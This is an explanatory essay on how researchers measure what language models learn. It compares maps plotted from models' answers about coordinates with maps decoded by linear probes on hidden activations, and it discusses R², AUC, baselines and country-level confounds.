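# Plotting a neural network's outputs and decoding its hidden states as evidence of what it has learned

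## What is the difference between plotting outputs and decoding hidden states?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs fit the data. A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It has billions of weights, and none of them has a label such as "capital of France". Researchers therefore have to measure what the network has learned, and they often plot the results. Some ask the network thousands of questions and plot the answers, which gives an output map. Others record numbers from the middle of the computation, train a small decoder to predict a chosen property from them, and plot the decoder's predictions, which gives a decoded map.

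### From a question to an answer

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, might be asked "Is 23 × 31 more than 400? Answer YES or NO." Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with a list of numbers called its embedding. From then on, the network keeps and updates one list of numbers at each token position, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the residual stream to a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

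*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer as an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. The attention block gathers information from the residual stream at the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The feed-forward block then transforms each position separately and adds its own result. At the first layer, the stream at "31" holds little more than that token's identity, but some layers later it can hold facts about the whole multiplication. The list of numbers at an intermediate layer for a given input is a hidden activation (also called a "representation" or "hidden state"). In the Llama-2 models it has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries per position.

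After the last layer, the network multiplies the final hidden activation by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If YES has a logit of 2.0 and NO has 0.5, the difference between them, called the margin, is 1.5. If we ignore all other tokens, the probability of YES is 1/(1 + *e*^−1.5), or about 0.82.

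### The two procedures

Now suppose a researcher wants a picture of what this network has learned about multiplying whole numbers from 1 to 40.

| Step | Output map | Decoded map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Lay out a grid of all 1,600 pairs (*a*, *b*) | Take the same 1,600 pairs and write down a label for each, here the true product |
| Measurement | Ask "Is *a* × *b* more than 400?" for each pair and read the logits of YES and NO | Run each pair through the network and record the hidden activation at a chosen layer and token |
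| Conversion | Turn each margin into a probability | Fit a probe on 1,280 pairs, then let it predict the product for the other 320 |
| Plot | Colour each cell of the grid by its probability | Plot the predictions for those 320 pairs |

A network that has mastered the task would produce an output map with one sharp, curved boundary and a decoded map that rises smoothly as either number grows. The land-and-water maps in *how does a blind model see the earth* use the method in the left-hand column, with latitude and longitude as the grid. When a company hides its model's logits, the author estimates the probabilities by asking the same question several times.

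The two kinds of map differ in where the readout comes from. In an output map, the network's own unembedding converts the hidden activation into an answer, and the researcher needs the correct answers only to grade the result. In a decoded map, the researcher uses the correct answers to build the readout.

The output map still depends on which question the experimenter chose. "More than 400?" shows only where the products cross 400, so a network that computes exact products and one that only estimates their size could produce nearly the same map. Converting the probabilities into a single value for each cell also hides information. If the network gives YES a probability of 0.008 and NO 0.002, with the remaining 0.99 on other words, the cell still shows 0.8, which looks confident.

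The picture in a decoded map may come from the labels used to train the probe. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) decoded the coordinates of places from Llama-2. They point out that even if a network encoded only which country a place is in, the probe would still put every place near the middle of the right country, because the training labels taught the probe where the countries are. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) put a general version of this point before all their other principles. They say that what researchers observe in a network depends partly on the operations and assumptions of the measurement, so those are part of the evidence.

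### How to fit a linear probe

A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen property from hidden activations. The idea has roots in brain imaging. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), neuroscientists apply linear classifiers to brain scans in which each measured point averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas researchers can inspect every activation in a language model. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because probes measure the network without changing it.

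Researchers fit a linear probe by ordinary regression. Suppose hidden activations have only two entries, and three training items have the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and the labels 10, 30 and 40. The probe has one weight per entry, and the weights 10 and 30 reproduce all three labels. For a new item with the activation (2, 1), it predicts 2 × 10 + 1 × 30 = 50, which the researchers can compare with the true label.

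For real activations, one stacks them as the rows of a matrix *A*, puts the labels in *Y*, and computes

$$\hat{W} = (A^T A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^T Y$$

This is ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights, scaled by λ. For a categorical label, such as true or false, the probe passes its weighted sums through a softmax to output probabilities.

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training items, so it needs both the penalty and a separate set of test items. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) follows a typical recipe, fitting a separate penalised classifier at each layer on 80% of the items and reporting its accuracy on the remaining 20%. A random split can still leak information if closely related items fall on both sides. The data in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) contained several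 written solutions to the same question, so the researchers kept all solutions to one question on the same side of the split.

A decoder more flexible than a weighted sum gives a better estimate of whether a layer contains the information in any form, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes. But finding the information there is weak evidence of learning, because no layer can contain more information about an object in a photograph than the photograph itself does. Linear probes can show whether the format of the information changes between layers. Alain and Bengio found that the error rate of linear probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, fell steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block. The layers were putting the information into a format that a linear probe could read more accurately. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018)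 argues for linear decoders because a single neuron can perform a linear readout, so if a linear decoder succeeds, the next stage of the system could read out the same information. However, a linear probe can miss information in a more complicated format, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent.

### Scores: R² and AUC

The usual score for a numerical property is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. Suppose three cities are at latitudes 10, 30 and 50. Their mean is 30, and the squared distances from the mean add up to 400 + 0 + 400 = 800. If a probe predicts 20, 30 and 40, its squared errors add up to 100 + 0 + 100 = 200, and R² is 1 − 200/800 = 0.75. A probe that always predicted 30 would score 0, and a worse one would score below 0. The probe in the example puts the cities in the right order, but it scores below 1 because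 its predictions are too close together.

For a yes-or-no property, many papers report AUC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two true statements score 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs (every pair except 0.4 and 0.6), so AUC is 5/6, about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can reach 1 and still misclassify many cases if the researcher sets the cut-off in the wrong place.

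A probe's score means little on its own, because it depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the network. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Even an untrained network can support a good probe. In Alain and Bengio's test on handwritten digits, passing the images through random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. One remedy Belinkov describes is to refit the same probe on random labels, since a probe that does nearly as well on those was memorising.

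Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing each score between a floor, which is the score a simple description of the input already achieves, and a ceiling, which is the best score any decoder could achieve from the full input. The useful quantity is (score − floor)/(ceiling − floor). Garg tried this on scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. On one dataset the probe's R² was 0.81, but a basic technical variable, how deeply each cell had been sequenced, already gave 0.60, and the probe recovered 57% of the gap between floor and ceiling. On another, the R² was only 0.57, but the floor was 0.13, and the probe recovered 52% of the gap. The raw scores differ widely but the two results are about equally good, so comparing probe scores across datasets without a floor is close to meaningless.

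### Pictures without labels

Researchers also plot hidden activations without a probe, by reducing thousands of dimensions to two. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. The methods t-SNE and UMAP are instead designed to keep neighbouring points together. For example, t-SNE calculates how likely each point is to be a neighbour of each other point, then arranges dots on a plane to match those likelihoods. None of these methods uses labels to place the dots, though researchers usually colour the dots by label afterwards.

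The distances in such plots can mislead. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that for any clustered dataset there is another with arbitrarily weak clusters that produces the same t-SNE plots. This is because adding the same constant to all the squared distances doesn't change the output. If points are 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters, their squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 to each makes the distances about 10.05 and 10.44, which leaves hardly any cluster structure, but the plot stays the same. The gaps between clusters in t-SNE and UMAP plots are also unreliable, but *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpret them. Repeated runs on the same data can also move clusters and outliers around, according to *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear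 Projections with Ensembles* (2026). These plots can suggest what to test with a probe, but I would not base a claim about a network on one alone.

### Decodable, used, expressed

If the probe for products scores well on held-out pairs compared with a sensible baseline, the product is decodable, meaning that a linear probe can extract it from the hidden activations. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rat looking for food in a maze. The rat's brain may carry detailed, linearly decodable information about the texture of the walls, even though that information makes no difference to finding the food.

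The network uses the product if later layers depend on it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, show how a probe can decode information that a network doesn't use. In their example, one half of a hidden activation contains a neat model of the world, but all later computation reads only the other half. A probe would find the model, but deleting it would change no output. Similarly, Hu and colleagues cite work in which the category of a seen object was decodable across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it. To show that a network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene by changing the hidden activation and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

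The third claim is about behaviour: a network expresses the product when its answers vary with it in the right way. An output map tests this. A network can use the product without expressing it. If the margin rises with the product, but only from 0.5 to 4 because of a bias towards YES, the probability of YES climbs from 0.62 to 0.98 and the answer is YES in every cell. A plot of the answers would look uniform, while a plot of the probabilities would show the slope. Correct behaviour also doesn't guarantee that a particular property is decodable. A network could answer all 1,600 questions correctly by storing a YES or NO for each pair, and a probe for the product might then find very little.

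## What does a map drawn from a model's answers show?

The 2025 experiment in *how does a blind model see the earth* is a convenient test of output maps because everyone knows what the correct picture looks like. Its author laid a grid over the globe, usually with a point every two degrees (180 × 90 = 16,200 points), then gave a model the latitude and longitude of each point and told it to reply with only "Land" or "Water". The author didn't ask the models to draw a globe because the result was likely to be a caricature that had little to do with what they knew about particular places.

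### From one answer to one pixel

Suppose the point is 10° N, 20° E, in southern Chad. Services that report a model's probabilities usually give them as natural logarithms, called log-probabilities. If "Land" has a log-probability of −0.36 and "Water" has one of −1.56, their probabilities are *e*^−0.36 ≈ 0.70 and *e*^−1.56 ≈ 0.21, and the other 0.09 goes to other tokens. A softmax over the two words gives land 0.70/(0.70 + 0.21) ≈ 0.77, so the pixel gets a colour 77% of the way from water to land. Logits would give the same result, because each log-probability is the logit minus the same constant, so the margin between the two words is still 1.2.

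Where a company hid these numbers, the author asked each question four times at temperature 1, a setting at which the software picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities, and used the share of "Land" answers. Four answers allow only five shades. A point with a true probability of 0.77 comes out as solid land 35% of the time and as 0.5 or less 23% of the time, so neighbouring points with identical probabilities can get different colours and the map looks speckled. Small probabilities usually don't show up either. Where the probability of land is 0.02, all four answers will be "Water" 92% of the time, and the pixel will look the same as one where the probability is 0.0001.

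The typical sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The author could afford only one sample per point for Claude Opus, so each point on that map is either all land or all water. One Gemini map still looked noisy with eight samples per point. This is weak evidence that the model's own probabilities were noisy, since going from four samples to eight should remove only about 30% of the sampling error.

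### From all land to continents

Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes in many sizes, so its maps show what changes with size. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights (also called parameters), put land everywhere. The model with 1.5 billion parameters put land mainly in the north-east of the map and little in the south-west. The map from the 7-billion-parameter model had smooth blobs, with rough versions of the Americas and Oceania separate from Eurasia. Africa and South America were recognisable in a larger model's map, and the biggest models' maps had cleaner coastlines.

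Larger models didn't always produce better maps. Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, produced a worse map than Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Good maps also had odd local errors. Readers of the post noticed that Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model made Australia huge, and that many models drew New Zealand separately but attached Madagascar to Africa.

The all-land map is harder to interpret than the good ones. The smallest Qwen might have learned nothing about coordinates, or it might be so biased towards answering "Land" that its probability of land stays above 0.5 everywhere, even if it varies with geography. Its size alone doesn't rule out learning a map. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) further trained a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size on sentences that gave the distance and direction between pairs of invented places. The 1,024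 places lay in a square 100 km wide, and the sentences never mentioned coordinates. After training on 80% of the pairs, the model predicted the distances for the remaining pairs with an average error of 0.11%. With 40% of the pairs in training, the error was 2.63%.

### Do smooth errors imply a sense of distance?

In the comments under the post, the author argued that the blobs are a sign that small models have an internal notion of geographical distance. Training text mentions populated places more often than empty ones, so a model that had memorised individual places should produce spikes of land around cities. The maps had large, smooth ellipses instead.

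The blobs do count against a simple list of memorised places. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* that the text of a coordinate doesn't make the map smooth by itself, because nearby coordinates can differ in several tokens while distant ones can share many. For example, 9.9° N and 10.1° N are 22 km apart and have no digit in common, but 10.1° N and 10.1° S are more than 2,200 km apart and differ by one letter. A model that gives similar answers for nearby points has therefore learned to treat the digits as quantities.

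But a model can compute a smooth function of latitude and longitude, and produce ellipses on a flat grid, without having learned distance on the Earth. It could score points higher the further north and east they are, which would be enough for the crude map from the second-smallest Qwen, without any information about how far apart two places are. The date line would make a better test, because 179° E and 179° W are only about 220 km apart at the equator but sit at opposite edges of the grid. If a model's errors ran smoothly across that line, and stretched over more degrees of longitude near the poles, where each degree covers less ground, I'd expect even a sceptic to accept that it had learned something like real distance.

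Another test is to hide part of the world during training. Chu and colleagues did this on a small scale by fine-tuning three models (training finished models further on a narrower set of examples) to describe locations in Los Angeles and London. They left whole regions out of the training data, then scored how closely the models' descriptions of those regions matched real ones. In Los Angeles, copying the descriptions from the four nearest training locations scored 0.521. Google's Gemma 4 scored 0.542 with coordinates written as text and 0.545 with a numerical encoding designed to preserve nearness. At locations the model had seen in training, text scored slightly higher than the encoding, 0.557 against 0.552. The differences are small, but they suggest that a model can learn some spatial structure from written coordinates, and that good answers at familiar locations are a poor test of whether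 it has. The land-and-water maps can't separate memory from generalisation in this way, because no continent was left out of the models' training data.

### Could the models have memorised a table?

Several commenters gave a more ordinary explanation, noting that Wikipedia articles about places often include coordinates and that the training text may contain whole databases of them, such as GeoNames. The author replied that the exact question was unlikely to appear in the training text and that the smooth errors looked like compression.

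Truong, Lau and Qi (2026), in *GPSBench*, tested this more directly on 14 models, the newest from 2025. They gave each model a city's name and one of its two coordinates, and asked for the other. A model that had memorised GeoNames should succeed, but the models came within 0.1° only 8.3% of the time on average, and the best reached 12.4%. This rules out wholesale memorisation of the database, but the models could still have memorised the best-known cities, which might be enough to sketch the continents if a model can also fill in the gaps.

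The same researchers shifted coordinates at random by up to about a kilometre and asked which city was there. Accuracy hardly changed, which they read as evidence of genuine understanding. I think this test is weaker than it looks, because a kilometre is only about 0.01°. The shift mostly changes the last digits, so a model that had memorised a table of rounded coordinates would also pass.

Their results by level of detail fit the land-and-water maps better. Given a coordinate, the models named the right country 59–97% of the time but the right city only 1–23% of the time. Knowledge that coarse can produce good continents on a two-degree grid without anything like a complete table. If a model did learn from tables, the explanation of its output map would change, but the map would still accurately show what the model can answer.

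### Asking for the same knowledge in other ways

Another objection is that someone could draw a good map of Africa from memory and still fail this test, because they have no idea what lies at 34° S, 18° E. The same might be true of language models.

In *GPT4GEO* (2023), Roberts, Das and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of settlements and asked for their coordinates, then gave it coordinates and asked for the names. GPT-4 was much better at giving coordinates than at naming settlements, which it got wrong in most cases. A map drawn from its answers would therefore give a very different impression of the model depending on which question was used.

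In *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) measured how place names affect models' answers. They asked models for the average July temperature at 15,395 points on land, ten times per point. GPT-5-mini's typical error was 3.7 °C when the question gave the country, region and nearest city as well as the coordinates, and 5.6 °C when it gave only the coordinates. Of the 13 set-ups they tested both ways, six got more than 20% worse without the place names, and the other seven, which were already the least accurate, barely changed. The place names don't contain the temperature, so the better models must have had climate knowledge that didn't show in their answers when they were given only coordinates.

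Extra context can also supply part of the answer. In *GeoLLM*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to estimate population density and found that adding an address and a list of nearby places improved its score 3.3-fold over coordinates alone. For a point in central Manhattan, the estimate rose from 5.2 to the correct 9.0 on a scale that ends at 9.9. But ten named places within 1.5 km already suggest a dense city, so the researchers trained simpler methods on the information in the prompt. With 1,000 training examples from around the world, the best of these accounted for 42% of the variation in population density, compared with 73% for GPT-3.5, so much of the improvement came from the model.

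City names sometimes mislead models, and adding coordinates can help. Truong and colleagues found that models put Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, apparently because Canada is north of the United States. Portland is actually further north, and the models answered correctly once the question included both cities' coordinates.

A model can also be asked to draw places. In 2023, one commenter asked GPT-4 to write code that drew countries, and thought the results showed far more geographic knowledge than its answers to the coordinate questions, although one drawing of Australia was a box. Roberts and colleagues asked GPT-4 for about 50 points around the edge of a country or continent. The points fell in roughly the right area, but the lines between them often crossed, and Africa was consistently wrong. Australia improved after several rounds of feedback. Drawings are hard to interpret as evidence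 because the model may be reproducing a familiar image, each point can depend on the ones before it, and feedback adds information from the person giving it. It would help to check, as another commenter proposed, whether a model makes the same mistakes in its drawings as in its land-and-water map. If Australia had the same wrong shape in both, the model would probably be using the same stored information for each.

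#### The mirrored coast of Brittany

In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille asked language models for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populated French municipalities, then connected the predicted positions of the border cities to outline France. Mistral-Small-24B produced a recognisable outline, and its base version (the model before any training to follow instructions) had an average error of 87 km. The smaller Mistral-7B produced a badly distorted outline, mostly because it had trouble producing negative longitudes.

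Brest, near the western tip of Brittany, has a longitude of about 4.5° W, which can be written as −4.5°. If a model leaves out the minus sign, the map puts Brest at 4.5° E, some 660 km away in Champagne. Towns closer to the Greenwich meridian move less, so Brittany appears in mirror image, with its westernmost towns furthest east. A model that had not learned where Brest is would be unlikely to get the distance from the meridian right and only the direction wrong. The fault is probably in how the model writes the answer, though asking it whether Brest is east or west of Paris would help to check this.

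The researchers' software added errors too. Models with 7 billion parameters or fewer sometimes put unusual characters in their answers, especially in French, and the program that read the answers then cut the coordinates to whole degrees. A degree of latitude is 111 km, so this could shift a city by more than the best model's average error. The researchers also excluded any model with more than 250 unreadable answers. Among the small models, only versions trained to follow instructions gave usable data, so a missing map may just mean that the model didn't follow the format. The researchers therefore also fitted a linear readout to the hidden activations.

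### Knowledge, question or fine-tuning?

Some features of an output map clearly come from the question. One of the Qwen 2.5 maps had a large cross made up of the points where latitude and longitude were the same number, such as 30° N, 30° E. No coastline follows those diagonals, so the repeated number must have changed the answers.

The effect of wording is less predictable. The exact phrasing hardly mattered for the land-and-water maps, according to their author, but Roberts and colleagues saw large differences between prompts. A commenter used the same pixel-by-pixel method to plot the Mandelbrot set, a well-known mathematical shape, and got visibly different pictures from GPT-4o with two prompts that should have been equivalent. It seems safest to try several wordings each time.

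Fine-tuning a model can change its map as much as switching to a different model would. The version of Qwen 2.5 specialised for writing code produced a much worse map than the general version, and Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, gave more confident answers than the original. But DeepSeek's theorem-proving model had almost the same map as the general model it was based on. One commenter compared the changes to adjusting the brightness and contrast of a photograph. Extra brightness corresponds to adding a constant to every margin, which moves the coastlines, and extra contrast corresponds to multiplying every margin, which makes the answers more confident. Neither changes the model's ranking of points by how likely they are to be land. One could therefore compute the AUC against the real coastlines before and after fine-tuning. If it stayed the same, the model kept its knowledge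 of geography and only its way of answering changed.

A lower AUC would mean the answers had become less informative, but the model might still have the knowledge. Truong and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen 3 model on their own geographical questions, and it became 25 percentage points less accurate at sorting cities by continent but better at calculating areas. The answers alone can't show whether the model lost the facts or stopped using them for that question.

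We can credit the model with the broad arrangement of the continents, because the question contains only two numbers and two possible answers, so a recognisable Africa must come from something the model learned. Errors that persist when the question changes are also good evidence of what it learned. In the temperature maps of Kuznetsov and colleagues, models whose estimates were too cold with place names also gave estimates that were too cold without them, and the same held for models whose estimates were too warm. Missing islands, mirrored coasts and all-land maps are much weaker evidence that a model hasn't learned the geography, because a bad question, a lost minus sign or a preference for one word can produce them even if it has.

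## What does a map decoded from hidden activations show?

A model can represent Brest's location correctly and still write its longitude without the minus sign. A probe avoids this problem because it reads the location from the hidden activations, before the model writes anything. The best-known map of this kind comes from Gurnee and Tegmark, who gave Meta's Llama-2 models only place names and decoded each place's latitude and longitude from the activations.

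### From a name to a point

The 39,585 names included cities, lakes and buildings, such as Los Angeles, the Caspian Sea and St. Peter's Basilica. Each place had a Wikipedia article with at least 5,000 views over three years, since a model is unlikely to know much about more obscure places. For each name, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token, the only position in the name where attention can draw on all its tokens. They then used ridge regression to fit one set of weights for latitude and another for longitude, and used these weights to predict the coordinates of places they had left out of the fit.

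At a layer 60% of the way through the network, R² was 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 for the 70-billion-parameter model. With an R² of 0.9, the typical error is about a third (√0.1) of the standard deviation of the true values. That is accurate enough to make the continents obvious on a plot, but not to locate a town. The same method gave an R² of 0.79–0.84 for the years historical figures died, but only 0.22–0.36 for places within New York City.

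The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models scored higher. Pythia, a family of open research models, scored lower than Llama-2, probably because it was trained on 300 billion tokens of text rather than 2 trillion. A more flexible probe with 256 artificial neurons raised the 70-billion-parameter model's R² only from 0.91 to 0.93, so a weighted sum recovers nearly all of the location information that the larger probe does.

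Putting a question about latitude and longitude before the name barely changed the score, which suggests that Llama-2 computes roughly where a place is whenever it processes the name. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score, and writing the name in capitals lowered it too, but by less.

In other models, the decoded map depends more on the question. Decoupes and Guille decoded French cities from the final layer and consistently got better results when the prompt asked where the city was than when it contained only the name. Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, applied the same kind of probe to models that take photographs as input. Without a question, the location signal in Google's Gemma 3 faded in the later layers until R² fell below zero. When the prompt asked for coordinates,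 Gemma kept much more of the signal, and Qwen2.5 reached an R² of 0.88 on photographs of landmarks. Layers near the output may keep a location only if the model needs it to produce the next words, so a poor map decoded from a late layer could just mean that the prompt didn't ask for the location.

### Leaving a country out

Gurnee and Tegmark mainly worried that the network might encode only which country each place is in, and that the probe might learn from the labels where the countries are. For example, a probe could assign a weight of 46 to an "in France" direction in the activations and 52 to an "in Poland" direction, and its latitudes would be roughly right for places in both countries.

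To test this, they refitted the probe without any places from one country, then used it to predict where those places were. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predictions landed closer to the true location. Random guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, the average score was 0.07 when the probe's training data included the country and 0.16 when it didn't. Predictions for the missing countries tended to be in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance.

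A probe that had learned only a separate weight for each country couldn't locate places in a country left out of its training. But the researchers called the result weak evidence, since the network could also encode larger regions. A "Balkans" direction, for example, would let a probe that had never seen Serbia put it in south-eastern Europe. The researchers also tried leaving out whole types of place, such as natural landmarks, and the average score for the largest model worsened only from 0.11 to 0.15. The probe therefore isn't relying on a separate code for each type.

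### A globe instead of an atlas

Latitude and longitude are awkward targets because a flat map has edges. jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, replaced them with positions in three dimensions. If the Earth has a radius of 1, a place at latitude φ and longitude λ has the coordinates

$$x = \cos\varphi\cos\lambda,\quad y = \cos\varphi\sin\lambda,\quad z = \sin\varphi$$

On the equator, 179° E and 179° W have the same *x* and *z*, and their *y* values are 0.017 and −0.017, so they are neighbours again. With the same list of names and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe's predictions were on average 535 miles (about 860 km) from the true positions, measured in a straight line through the Earth.

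The globe's shape comes from the labels, as the atlas's did. A probe can assign "in France" a point on a sphere as easily as a point on a sheet. The author also removed about 7,000 places because the model gave the wrong country for them. Removing them makes the picture cleaner, but it leaves only places whose country the model can name, which is the information a probe would need to sort places by country.

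Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) tested the shape itself for the night sky in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, using 188 stars, constellations and other objects in 25 unfinished sentences such as "the closest constellation to X is". In six of the seven models they tried, a linear readout predicted the position of an object left out of the fit, with an R² of 0.65–0.85 and a median error of 12–21° at best. They then compared how well a sphere and a flat chart explained the distances between the activations. A flat chart needs a coordinate that jumps where its edge cuts through the sky, and that coordinate explained none of the distances in the eight strongest principal components. The activations themselves therefore fit a sphere better, at least for the sky and with prompts about which objects are close together.

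### Could word associations produce the same map?

Two commenters on the globe post raised a different objection, that much simpler models might produce a similar map because places near each other tend to appear together in text. The simplest such models are static embeddings, which learn one fixed vector for each word from the words it occurs with and do not process context.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how these vectors can come to contain a map. The training text determines a table of associations, each roughly the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. Suppose three towns A, B and C lie along a coast, and the associations fall with distance:

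| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Static embeddings keep the strongest patterns in such a table (its leading eigenvectors). Here the strongest has the same sign for all three towns, so it only marks them as a group. The next is (1, 0, −1), which puts the towns in order even though no sentence stated a position. With many places, the patterns become waves across the map, starting with the broadest. A linear probe can add these waves to approximate latitude or longitude. The researchers proved that if association depends only on distance, the probe's error shrinks as it uses more waves. For the 48 contiguous US states, they found similar broad patterns in word embeddings, text-embedding models and a language model.

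The patterns are also robust. When the researchers deleted every direct association between months, the embeddings still arranged the months in a circle, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season. By the same reasoning, a French town's vector can encode its location through the town's association with words for food or local government, even if no neighbouring town is mentioned.

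In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how well static word embeddings could reproduce the best-known decoded map, from Gurnee and Tegmark. The experiment kept their places, training-test split and ridge regression, but replaced the hidden activations with static vectors. For a name like "Sydney Opera House", the input to the probe was the average of the vectors for its words. The standard embeddings GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText gave R² values of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59. Llama-2-7B's hidden activations gave 0.87 in the same experiment, close to the published figure.

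An average of word vectors can't distinguish places that share a name. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to that article and from the other articles it is linked with. These are the results for the 5,984 test places that have such a vector:

| Input to the probe | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
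| --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B activation | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B activation | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B, a transformer with 2.8 billion parameters, on R², but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so putting a few places on the wrong continent can cancel out a lot of precision elsewhere. Pythia must make more of these very large errors, but its typical prediction is much closer, so I would not call the two maps equally good.

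The comparison also favors the article vectors. Each vector already belongs to an identified place, whereas a transformer has to work out the place from its name, and the vectors come from Wikipedia, the source of the test places. Barenholtz presents them as proof that fixed associations can be enough once the place is known, not as a fair competitor to a transformer.

Some of the associations are easy to recognise. GloVe vectors for eastern places tend to be closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", vectors for western places to those for the names of American universities, and vectors for southern places to the one for "dengue". A probe can combine many such associations to estimate a place's coordinates, even though none of these words specifies a coordinate.

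Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found that a handful of labels is enough to extract some geography. They used a commercial Google model that turns a whole text into one vector. For each coordinate, they took two pairs of places at opposite extremes, added up the differences between their vectors, and ranked other famous places along the resulting direction. The correlation with the true values was 0.80 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. So few labels can't have supplied the location of each country, so the geography must already be in the vectors. The Statue of Liberty had one of the worst errors, perhaps because "statue" and "liberty" are common words with no particular location, or because the statue has many replicas.

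### A map or a sorting by country?

To interpret the high R² values, Barenholtz built a predictor that uses only each place's true country. It gives every place the average coordinates of the training places in that country, so Lille and Marseille get the same coordinates. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any of the language models. Most of the variation in the data is between countries, so a network that had sorted places by country, but encoded nothing about where they are within each country, could produce a decoded map with an R² above 0.9.

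In a related test, Barenholtz replaced each of the probe's predictions for Llama-2-7B with the average prediction for the place's true country. This removed all detail about positions within countries, but R² still rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Correcting the country therefore raised the overall score by more than losing that detail lowered it.

A separate score is needed to detect that finer detail. For example, Lille, Lyon and Marseille are at latitudes 50.6, 45.8 and 43.3, which differ from their mean of 46.6 by about 4.0, −0.8 and −3.3. If a probe predicts 47, 46 and 45, its predictions differ from their own mean by 1, 0 and −1. The correlation between the two sets of differences is 0.98, because the order and rough spacing are right even though the predictions span only two degrees. A predictor that uses only the country gives all three cities the same latitude,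 so there are no differences to correlate, and Barenholtz counts this as 0.

Across all countries, Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude on this test, Pythia-2.8B scored 0.20 and 0.12, and GloVe scored 0.06 and 0.05. So the probe on Llama-2 recovers some order within countries, but not much. The results for years of death are similar. Predicting the year from the century alone gives an R² of almost exactly 1, and none of the probes ordered people well within a century.

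These tests show that an R² of 0.9 on its own is no evidence that Llama-2 has a map rather than a sorting of places by country. They don't prove that it has only a list of countries, because a perfect map would also put every place in the right country, and differences between countries dominate any worldwide score.

Using a single city would avoid the problem with countries, although neighbourhoods could cause it too. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports decoding the latitude and longitude of Manhattan street intersections from a trained transformer with an R² of 0.988. But a transformer of the same design with random weights gave 0.53 for latitude and 0.47 for longitude, so training accounts for only part of the score.

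### What the language models add

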